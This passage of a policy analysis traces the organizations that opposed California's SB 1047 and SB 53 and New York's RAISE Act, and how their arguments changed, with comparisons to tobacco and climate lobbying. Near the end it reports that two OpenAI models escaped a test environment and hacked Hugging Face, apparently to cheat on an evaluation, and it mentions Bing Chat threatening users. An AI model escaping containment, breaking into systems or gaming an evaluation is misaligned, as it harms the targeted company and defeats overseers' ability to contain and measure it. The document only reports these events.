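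Unequal list lengths also distort the score. A list of nine can't score higher than 0.43 against a list of 21, and the list of SB 53's opponents reached that maximum. The counts are clearer than the score. Every registered opponent of SB 53 had also opposed SB 1047, but 12 of the 21 groups on the SB 1047 list were not on the SB 53 list.

Several of the 12, such as the land title association, had no obvious stake in AI. But the early core of the opposition also shrank. CalChamber (2024) sent the first joint letter against SB 1047 in March on behalf of eight associations, including itself. Only four of those eight registered a position on SB 53, and all four had softened from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended". SB 53 was a much milder bill, so some of this change would be expected if the groups' stated objections to SB 1047 were sincere.

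Turnover among the letters' signers was different. Three groups signed the veto letter but not the New York letter. Two of them, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, represent businesses in one part of California and had little reason to write to Albany. The three groups that joined for the New York letter, CCIA, the Software and Information Industry Association and the software trade group BSA, were already on the official SB 1047 list.

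All 14 organizations on the SB 53 list or the RAISE Act letter had already appeared on the official SB 1047 list, the veto letter or the think-tank letter of June 2024. Those three earlier documents include 34 organizations in total. This is evidence against the idea that each fight recruits new opponents, at least among groups that sign letters or appear on official lists.

On paper, the supporters changed far more than the opponents, keeping fewer of their members and gaining more new ones. Only 11 of the 41 groups that registered full or qualified support for SB 1047 did so for SB 53, but 43 others joined them, including Anthropic, Common Sense Media, the state labor federation and several parents' groups. These counts treat a group's differently named branches as one.

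A few signatories connect parts of the opposition that were separate in 2024. ALEC Action (2024), the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, reports that the think-tank letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) went to the legislature on June 14. Four days later, the Assembly's official list had 21 names, none of which were on that letter. The R Street Institute was the only organization to sign both the think-tank letter and the August veto letter. By May 2025, it was signing alongside CCIA and BSA.

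Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, appears even more often. He signed the June 2024 letter and an *Open Letter* asking for a veto of SB 1047, and he signed the RAISE Act letter as an individual. In January 2026 he signed a letter organized by Americans for Prosperity (2026) that asked Congress to override state AI laws temporarily. Logan Kolas signed both the June 2024 and January 2026 letters. At least three other signers of the June 2024 letter also signed the *Open Letter*. These repeat signers are the best evidence of a policy network, although a few people who sign many letters can make a small network look larger than it is.

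### Opponents missing from the lists

The official SB 1047 opposition list from June 2024 includes no AI developers or venture capital firms, although Google, Meta, OpenAI and a16z all opposed the bill that year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it, and a year later published a letter from associations supporting the ten-year moratorium (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The AI Alliance opposed SB 1047 and later the RAISE Act. A count based on the official lists would miss all of these organizations.

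Companies can also act through their associations without being named. CalChamber wrote in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members before the vote on SB 1047, that "many of our members" had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Only AI companies had signed those, so CalChamber's members evidently included some of the companies that the bill would have bound. But membership doesn't show what a company thinks of a particular bill, because an association may oppose a bill that some of its members like or that most of them haven't read.

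Shared wording can reveal ties that lists of signatories don't show. In its March 2024 letter, CalChamber described President Biden's executive order, then the testing guidelines under way at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and finally warned that SB 1047 "would likely result in confusion". Five months later, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) made the same points in the same order and ended with the same phrase. NVCA's staff may have worked from the CalChamber letter, or both groups may have worked from a common draft. The resemblance does not prove either, since part of it comes from both groups paraphrasing the same federal order, but it is worth investigating.

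The lists of opponents also have clerical problems. BSA appears as "BSA the Software Alliance" on one bill's list and "Business Software Association" on the other's. Counting those as two organizations would put the overlap between SB 1047 and SB 53 at 8 ÷ 22, or 0.36. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded eight opponents of SB 53 as of September 9. Chamber of Progress was not among them, but the Assembly's analysis included it two days later. The Assembly's staff also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

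### Developers that differ from bill to bill

Even a company's position on a famous bill can be misreported in the literature. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists OpenAI among the supporters of SB 1047, while Kohler names it as an opponent.

AI companies took different sides on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that the company opposed the bill and that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office the same month, Wiener complained that the letter didn't criticize any of the bill's provisions.

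The mistake may have come from a news story Chun and colleagues cite about AI workers who supported the bill, since someone could easily have attributed the workers' view to their employer. The table has at least one other error, giving Wiener's first name as Anthony. A network built from this table would wrongly place OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

The developers' positions over two years look like this:

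| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measured support, after amendments | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not on the official lists | Had asked for federal rules that override state ones |
| Google | Opposed | Not on the official lists | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the official lists | Lobbied for it |
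| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers about it | Not on the official lists | Lobbied for it |

The last column relies partly on a Financial Times report from June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in the New York Times that month. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, had supported SB 1047.

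The middle column is the hardest to interpret. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI may have found SB 53 tolerable. They may also have left the lobbying to CCIA and TechNet, which asked for further amendments until the end. By then lawmakers had already dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that gets concessions like these through its associations has little reason to oppose the bill in its own name.

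### Two readings of Anthropic's support

Anthropic is the clearest exception among the developers, and people disagree about why.

The charitable reading is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. According to Kohler, the company argued in 2024 that AI could enable serious misuse within as little as one to three years, and doubted that the market or Congress would address this in time. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could give labs "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs. A company that takes safety seriously has a good reason to want such a law, because otherwise it pays for precautions that its rivals can skip.

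The same facts also allow a less charitable reading. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize what it and other frontier companies already did. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic, and could require more from any competitor that had done less. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear.

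The usual regulatory capture argument, that regulation keeps start-ups out, fits SB 53 poorly. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly raised the concern that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Any advantage Anthropic gains from SB 53 would be over Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

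Anthropic asked California to amend SB 1047 by removing the proposed Frontier Model Division, and later criticized the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Both positions could reflect a belief that regulators would write bad technical rules or a desire to keep its own discretion.

Sincere concern and commercial self-interest predict different behavior from Anthropic only when a rule would reduce the risk but hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, such as a mandatory delay that fell hardest on the leading company while Anthropic was in the lead. Support for such a rule would be strong evidence of sincere concern. Opposition would be weaker evidence against it, since the company could honestly think the rule was a bad one. Until such a case arises, it seems most likely that both motives are at work. Anthropic's motives matter less to the shape of the coalition than its positions on particular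 bills. Opponents of frontier bills can't count on its help, and supporters can't assume it will back every bill.

### Investors and the companies they want to beat

Venture capital firms and large technology companies fought SB 1047 together but disagreed about whom it would help. Chamber of Progress quoted an ally, Freedom with AI, which called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps", although some of the largest technology companies also opposed it.

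Groups with competing interests also opposed the same bill in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had both lobbied against the RAISE Act and were pressing the governor to reject it. NetChoice's members include Google, Meta and Amazon, while the American Innovators Network represents start-ups and is backed by a16z and Y Combinator. The American Innovators Network warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the law would hand much of the market to "entrenched tech companies", a category that includes NetChoice's members. The two groups could make separate arguments because both wanted only a veto.

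Such an alliance holds together more easily against a bill than in favor of one. The disagreement came out over SB 53, when CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small developers, such as China's DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. The objection is reasonable on safety grounds, but start-up investors would be unlikely to welcome the obvious remedy of extending the law to start-ups. If Congress ever gets close to a federal standard, the trade groups and start-up investors could divide again over which companies it covers, and this time neither side could settle the matter by asking for a veto.

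The lists show no newcomers, but there was at least one, the American Innovators Network, which organized in 2025 and worked through lobbying and petitions. New money and new groups seem to have entered mainly on the investors' side, which fits the evidence that SB 1047 changed investors more than it changed the large companies.

### Conservatives on both sides

Republicans are divided too, mostly over which level of government should make the rules. Investors and officials close to President Trump, such as Andreessen and Sacks, want light federal regulation and as little as possible from the states. Populists such as Steve Bannon distrust the technology companies. Republican state officials have their own laws to protect, whatever they think of the companies.

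The 2025 moratorium set these groups against each other. In June, 260 state legislators asked Congress to drop it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. MacKenzie reports in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that 40 state attorneys general had sent a similar letter the month before. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, organized a letter from 17 Republican governors shortly before the Senate vote.

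Conservative organizations have mostly taken the other side. Americans for Prosperity, which the Koch brothers founded, led the January 2026 letter for federal preemption, and ALEC Action had signed against SB 1047. A group of state legislators can oppose one state's bill without contradiction, but an organization's position may reveal little about the views of the people it represents. Many Republican legislators would probably agree with ALEC Action about SB 1047 and with the 260 about the moratorium.

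Supporters of frontier safety rules should therefore be careful about counting these Republicans as allies. According to MacKenzie, the 260 legislators were worried about laws on issues like consumer transparency and protections for artists. A Tennessee Republican who wants to keep the state's law against cloning singers' voices has no particular reason to vote for a bill that requires safety plans or incident reports. The split makes it harder for opponents to override state laws, but it hasn't done much to help pass a frontier safety bill.

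### A comparison with the climate countermovement

Sociologists have mapped the groups opposing climate policy in much more detail than those opposing AI safety regulation, and two studies show what evidence of a durable network looks like.

*Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) traces the funding of US think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that had worked against climate action. Its author, Robert Brulle, took their incomes from tax records and matched the organizations to a database of foundation grants. The final sample covered 91 organizations and 140 foundations from 2003 to 2010. Together the organizations took in just over $900 million a year, including an average of $64 million a year in grants that Brulle could trace to foundations, most of them conservative.

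The $900 million is the groups' income for all purposes, though people often misquote it as the amount spent on opposing climate policy. Many of the groups also work on taxes, schools and health care, and even the $64 million wasn't all for climate work. Brulle's more useful finding is that the grants he could trace from ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations fell away late in the period, while more money came through Donors Trust, which lets donors give without being named. The organizations kept operating as their funding sources changed.

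In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), Justin Farrell mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organizations and used a computer model to sort 40,785 texts the organizations had produced between 1993 and 2013 into topics. Groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more likely to have produced polarizing texts than groups that hadn't, and they wrote about different topics, including the supposed benefits of carbon dioxide. Farrell concluded that corporate funding influenced what the groups wrote. That is plausible, though funders may also have picked groups that already wrote what they liked.

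Nobody has documented a network like the climate opposition's behind the opposition to AI regulation, and there may not be one yet. The signature lists cover about a year and a half, while Brulle had eight years of financial records and Farrell had twenty-one years of texts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and ALEC were among the climate groups Brulle studied, and both signed the June 2024 letter against SB 1047, ALEC through its advocacy arm. Opponents of AI regulation may therefore not need to build a new network, because part of the old one can take up the subject when it becomes useful.

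To match Brulle's evidence, researchers would need several years of tax filings showing the same funders paying for AI work at many of the same groups. Nonprofits usually file a year or more after they give or receive the money, so filings for 2025 and 2026 are only beginning to appear. To match Farrell's evidence, researchers would need to trace staff and board members across the groups and check whether shared funding coincides with shared arguments. It would be especially informative if a major funder such as a16z lost interest and the groups kept going, as the climate groups did.

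Researchers could also run an easier test now by calculating the overlap between the opponents of SB 1047 and the opponents of a California privacy bill from 2022, before the fight over frontier AI began. Many of the fourteen returning organizations lobby on every technology bill, whether it concerns privacy, app stores or children's use of social media. If the overlap is also about 0.4, the core of the AI opposition is mostly the ordinary technology lobby working on a new subject. A much lower figure would mean that AI had brought together groups that didn't usually work side by side.

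## Do opponents change their arguments and demands from bill to bill?

Opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act repeated many of the arguments made against SB 1047, but their demands changed. In 2024, most opponents wanted California to pass nothing. By December 2025, technology lobbyists were asking New York to copy the law California had just enacted. This change may reflect learning, but groups also change their message when the bill is different or they are addressing someone new.

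### Repetition, tailoring and learning

Repeated arguments are the easiest to recognize. Dean Ball had compared AI developers to Ford, and in May 2025 R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* made a similar comparison, saying that liability for misuse was "like holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". Opponents can even repeat an argument after legislators have removed the provision it attacks. In August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) warned Governor Newsom that New York's bill would require outside audits, although New York's legislators had removed that requirement before they passed the bill in June.

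Tailoring means giving different audiences different messages at about the same time. The American Innovators Network (AIN), the start-up group backed by a16z, sent New York legislators a memo in June 2025. City & State (2025) reported that AIN began the memo by supporting "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications". AIN's campaign page for the public began with "Hundreds of thousands of New York jobs are at risk."

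A change in a group's arguments or demands counts as learning if it can be traced to an earlier fight. The best evidence comes from comparing what the same group said before and after that fight, because a new argument from a new group may only reflect the change of speaker. There should also be a link between the fight and the change, such as a memo that gives the reason, or the use of a document or law that the fight produced. Timing alone isn't enough, because the bills changed too.

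### SB 53: a narrower bill and narrower objections

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group to propose rules for frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. The group's final report, in June 2025, favored disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) compares the two bills. SB 53 kept the published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the duty on computing centers to check what large customers were training. Developers would have to explain how they handled catastrophic risks and follow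 their own plan, but the state would not set what the plan had to achieve.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a 37–0 vote in the state Senate in May 2025. Lawmakers added audits to the bill that summer, so the vote is weak evidence of support for them. The Consumer Technology Association objected to the audits at once and reminded Newsom that they had been one of the problems with SB 1047.

OpenAI's request changed more. When it opposed SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) wanted states to leave frontier models alone and work on issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring. A year later, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) made Newsom a proposal on the company's behalf. California would treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement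 with a federal agency. OpenAI had already made commitments of this kind.

OpenAI's demands did change, but the cause is uncertain. The Senate had struck the moratorium on state AI laws six weeks before Lehane's letter, which made it less realistic to ask states to do nothing. OpenAI had also just announced that it would sign the European code, so it had something to offer that it lacked in 2024. The letter mentions neither SB 1047 nor the moratorium.

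In a joint letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked lawmakers to excuse developers from responsibility for models that outsiders had substantially modified, to allow more time for investigating incidents, and to give companies 60 days to fix a violation before paying a penalty. These requests suggest that they expected the bill to pass. They also argued against the bill by quoting the working group's report, which existed only because the previous bill was vetoed. The report gave them better support for their main complaint, that the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models, but the complaint itself was by their own account "consistent with our position in SB 1047".

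Lawmakers made substantial concessions in September. Besides dropping the audits, they raised the revenue threshold for the main duties to $500 million, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred cities from regulating frontier models. The new maximum fine was $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at that threshold. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for any model above the bill's $100 million threshold. OpenAI also got part of its request, because a state agency may accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict, though not compliance with the European code.

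Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased. It also reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of these companies, had called for a veto. Collin McCune of a16z credited the law with "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but objected that it regulated how developers build AI.

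### The RAISE Act: California's law as the limit

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said he had shown a draft to the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2024 and a second draft that December. He said some gave detailed comments, while venture capital groups in California chose not to comment and later became some of the bill's loudest opponents.

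Bores originally proposed a safety plan, an outside review of it, protection for employees who flag risks, and disclosure of major incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers dropped the outside review and the employee protections before the final vote, the latter because Bores's office thought state labor law already covered most of the same conduct. The bill kept two features of SB 1047 that California had abandoned. It defined large developers by what they spent on computing, which would include a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

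Opponents of New York's RAISE Act first tried to defeat it. CCIA (2025) asked Governor Hochul to veto it, arguing that developers can't control what others do with their models. NetChoice (2025) added that making companies describe how they would reduce critical harm compels speech and so violates the First Amendment, an argument that had played little part in the fight over SB 1047. NetChoice had learned this argument outside AI safety, in its lawsuit against California over rules for websites, and it cited a 2024 ruling from that case.

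AIN also tried to sway the public. Transformer found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed its advertisements about the RAISE Act more than six million times for almost $60,000. One contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The RAISE Act's sponsors later wrote, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. Transformer documented much less spending by AIN.

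New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, sign the original, and have lawmakers enact the changes the following year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists used this stage to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening offer copied the California law almost word for word. The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a duty to describe safety measures in detail, and a new state office with power to write further rules, but lost the spending threshold and the ban on release.

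| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties, besides 10^26 operations | $100 million to train the model | $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million in computing costs | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
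| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. She had complained that the original act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's.

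The argument for uniformity is the best evidence that opponents learned. In 2024 no state had a frontier safety law, so calling for uniformity could only mean that California should wait for Congress. Once SB 53 existed, it could also mean that New York should go no further than California. The industry was now using a law that several of its associations had tried to stop three months earlier. Bores said the final deal had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". The evidence would be stronger if Axios had named the lobbyists, because Hochul's staff could easily have thought of copying California on their own.

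Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York City's technology companies, softened its position on the RAISE Act within months. In June, Tech:NYC (2025) said that the act and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". In December, it welcomed the version aligned with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The bill had changed in between, so the group may simply have got what it wanted. The American Innovators Network moved less. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, it said that it shared the law's intent but still complained of a growing patchwork.

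### What the sponsors learned

The sponsors changed at least as much as the opponents did. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened, which made it awkward for Newsom to veto a second bill for lacking evidence. The bill also followed most of the advice Kohler and Klaus gave after the veto. It had no perjury penalties or unfamiliar legal standards, and it kept what they called the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and the state checks them. Anthropic mentioned the "lessons learned" from SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53.

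In New York, the sponsors used an opponent's evidence to support their own bill. On August 11, 2025, Lehane had cited the European code as a reason for California to ask less of companies that signed it. Ten days later, Gounardes and Bores cited the same code in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025) as proof that companies could do what the RAISE Act required. The final law also states that it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests that this limit could help the law survive a lawsuit over interstate commerce. The limit also partly answers the coalition's complaint that New York was becoming a "de facto national regulator".

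This makes the opponents' influence harder to measure. The veto had taught the sponsors which provisions to avoid, and Wiener left the ban on release out of SB 53 before anyone had to lobby against it. A list of the amendments that opponents won in 2025 would therefore miss what may have been their largest gain.

### Which arguments rose and fell

The table below rates how prominent each argument was in opponents' letters, campaign pages and public remarks. "Strong" means the argument was central for at least two organizations or headlined a public campaign. "Some" means it played a smaller part, and "none" means it did not appear in the statements. The last period begins in late 2025, when the campaign for a federal law picked up again. The ratings are judgment calls, and a second coder would probably place a few of them one step higher or lower.

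| Argument | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Late 2025 and 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to start-ups | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Mostly steady |
| China | Strong | Some | None | Strong | Falls in state fights, returns in federal ones |
| Patchwork of state laws | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Rises |
| Speculative risk | Strong | None | Strong | Some | Depends on the bill |
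| Hidden funders | Some | None | None | Strong | Rises, but not in letters to lawmakers |
| Jobs | Some | Some | Strong | Unclear | Rises in New York |
| Children | None | None | Some | Strong | Appears |

The patchwork argument spread more than it changed. OpenAI had warned Wiener about a "patchwork of state laws" in 2024, and OpenAI (2025) used almost the same phrase when it published its letter to Newsom. By then others had made the argument central. McCune told Reuters that the precedent for state regulation was the "biggest danger" of SB 53, in remarks reprinted by Industry Insider — California. Leading the Future dismissed the RAISE Act as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The argument could have spread without opponents learning anything, because a patchwork requires more than one state bill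 and by the autumn of 2025 there were two.

More surprisingly, opponents went from calling risks speculative to objecting that a bill left real risks unaddressed. In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements "premature", and academic critics called its benefits "hypothetical". In May 2025 the coalition letter against the RAISE Act also called that bill "premature" and objected to liability for "theoretical harms". But four months later, the joint letter on SB 53 complained that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

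CCIA signed both letters. In May it argued against any such law and made the danger sound theoretical. By September it was describing the danger as real and arguing that a law should also bind smaller developers. Organizations don't choose every word of the joint letters they sign, and it is consistent to think that a danger is real but that a particular bill won't reduce it. Even so, the shift looks more like tailoring the argument to the goal than a change of mind.

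Opponents also used China to support two different arguments. Lehane warned that inconsistent state rules would help companies in "the communist-led People's Republic of China", while the joint letter on SB 53 cited DeepSeek as a reason to widen the bill. Neither the coalition letter against the RAISE Act nor AIN's campaign page mentions China. Leading the Future kept making the China argument nationally, where Congress is an obvious audience.

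Opponents emphasized jobs when they addressed voters. OpenAI's 2024 letter said that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. On its campaign page, AIN turned this into a warning that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk, although its advertisements on X mentioned only "thousands" of technology jobs. The claim about hidden funders was mostly a taunt on social media in 2024, and it does not appear in the coalition letter, on AIN's page or in the letters about SB 53. It later spread on podcasts and in the publicity for Leading the Future, perhaps because attacking someone's donors motivates allies more than it persuades a governor.

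Opponents have most recently added child safety to their arguments and demands. AIN's page argued that the RAISE Act would have "little impact on the safety of kids", and by December 2025 a16z was proposing federal protections for minors. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) endorsed a California bill on chatbots and children. Supporting such a bill lets a company favor regulation without accepting new duties on how it trains frontier models, although by then OpenAI was also asking for some of those duties.

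OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is the largest reversal by any opponent of SB 1047. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, as well as monitoring of models during training and testing. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. A break-in that injures nobody may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which lawmakers narrowed in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns.

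OpenAI learned from an accident here rather than from a legislative fight. It may also have seen an advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" against newer competitors, though he thought the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself had written to Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

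### The comparison with tobacco

Bores told Transformer that the venture capital groups' spending reminded him of Big Tobacco and Big Oil. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) gives the most detailed account of how tobacco companies argued. It builds its model from 65 papers about the industry's fights against taxes and marketing limits. Researchers know an unusual amount about those fights because US litigation forced the companies to release more than 14 million internal documents.

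Ulucanlar and colleagues analyzed papers from two earlier systematic reviews. They began with the papers on taxes, broke each one into its smallest ideas, and labeled every idea as either an argument or a technique. They grouped these into a draft classification, then coded the papers on marketing and revised the draft wherever the new material didn't fit. Finally, they worked out how the categories affected one another.

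In the policy dystopia model, companies exaggerate the harm a policy would do and deny its benefits. Tobacco companies said that controls would destroy jobs, encourage smuggling, break trade law and let the wrong people profit. They also said that the evidence was weak, or that voluntary codes already worked. They argued that some policies would backfire, for example that plain packaging would make cigarettes a "forbidden fruit" for teenagers. The model is named for the future these claims together describe, in which everyone is worse off.

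The actions spread the story. Companies recruited allies and created front groups, produced and spread favorable research, lobbied officials, sued, and in some cases helped the smugglers they warned about. Arguments and actions support each other. A warning about lost jobs attracts shopkeepers and unions to the coalition, and people believe the warning more readily when these allies repeat it.

The arguments against AI regulation fit this scheme closely. AIN said the RAISE Act would crush start-ups (a cost) and benefit large companies (the wrong people profit), and that many developers "already follow internal safety protocols" (no need for a law). The coalition added in its letter that consumers "may ultimately be less protected" (the policy will backfire).

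But the fit is limited evidence of bad faith, because the model sorts arguments by type and not by whether they are true. People who honestly object to a bad law would also say that it costs too much and achieves too little. The case against the tobacco companies rests on their private papers, such as a 1989 Philip Morris plan for the company to speak sometimes "as independent scientists". Nobody has a similar archive for AI companies. Ulucanlar and colleagues also acknowledged that the papers they reviewed came mostly from high-income countries and that some covered events as far back as the 1970s.

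The model is more useful for following demands. It lists the tobacco companies' aims, which were first to defeat a proposal, then to delay or weaken it, prevent future laws, overturn the law, and avoid complying with it. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a study of New Zealand's repealed tobacco laws, treats these as a sequence in which companies move on to the next aim when the last one fails. Opponents of AI bills defeated SB 1047, weakened SB 53, and weakened and delayed the RAISE Act. Some of them also sought a federal law to stop states from regulating AI at all, as tobacco companies had once used state law to stop cities from regulating tobacco. Any persistent group that couldn't get its first choice would probably do something similar, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone copied the tobacco companies.

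### Calls for more evidence

The best-known charge against the tobacco companies is that they manufactured doubt. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016), a commentary published alongside the study, describes how the companies paid researchers, developed studies and set up their own organizations and journals to distort the scientific record on smoking and disease.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can have a similar effect. Their examples include Newsom's veto message, a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, and an essay by Martin Casado of a16z. They asked readers to guess the sources of three unattributed statements, which came from 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the letter about SB 1047. They also reported that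 five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for a high standard of evidence, including Li, had company ties that the article didn't list. They cautioned, however, that people who call for more evidence are a diverse group and often disagree.

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that if lawmakers demand evidence of danger before they require disclosure, and companies can keep that evidence to themselves, the standard may never be met. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce information, and they list fifteen goals for such rules.

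The obvious objection is that uncertainty about AI risk is real. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and researchers could count the deaths. In 2024 no frontier model had caused anything like the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes an international panel of experts on this "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The same sentence about needing more evidence can be misleading about cigarettes and correct about AI, so the guessing game is weak evidence of motives.

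A better test is whether people who ask for evidence support rules that would collect it. SB 53 is a good case because it mostly requires disclosure and incident reporting. Newsom, who had asked for evidence in his veto message, signed it, and Li's working group had recommended much of what it contains. Casado had wanted to understand AI's marginal risk before any new regulation, but his firm's federal roadmap meets the test only partly. It suggests government testing but asks developers to disclose little about safety. Someone could also oppose SB 53 because it is a state law, and the fair question then is whether they would support a federal law that collected as much information.

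The Hugging Face incident has since supplied some of the missing evidence. It showed that frontier models could break into a real company's systems without a person directing them, but it provides much less evidence about biological weapons or mass casualties.

### The claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, accuses AI executives of advertising extreme future dangers so that politicians will neglect present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and conclude that only the companies can control what they have made (Kayser-Bril, 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*). The article contrasts this tactic with that of the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research.

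The main evidence is a change in how officials talked. A European Commission document from 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, a few months after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public warning about extinction, the Commission's president repeated the warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

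The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril infers the motive from it and cites no internal document. Talk of extreme risk has also brought the companies new duties. The AI Act, for example, singles out models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk". Even if the warnings were a plan to avoid regulation, they also helped to produce SB 1047, which several of the largest developers later opposed.

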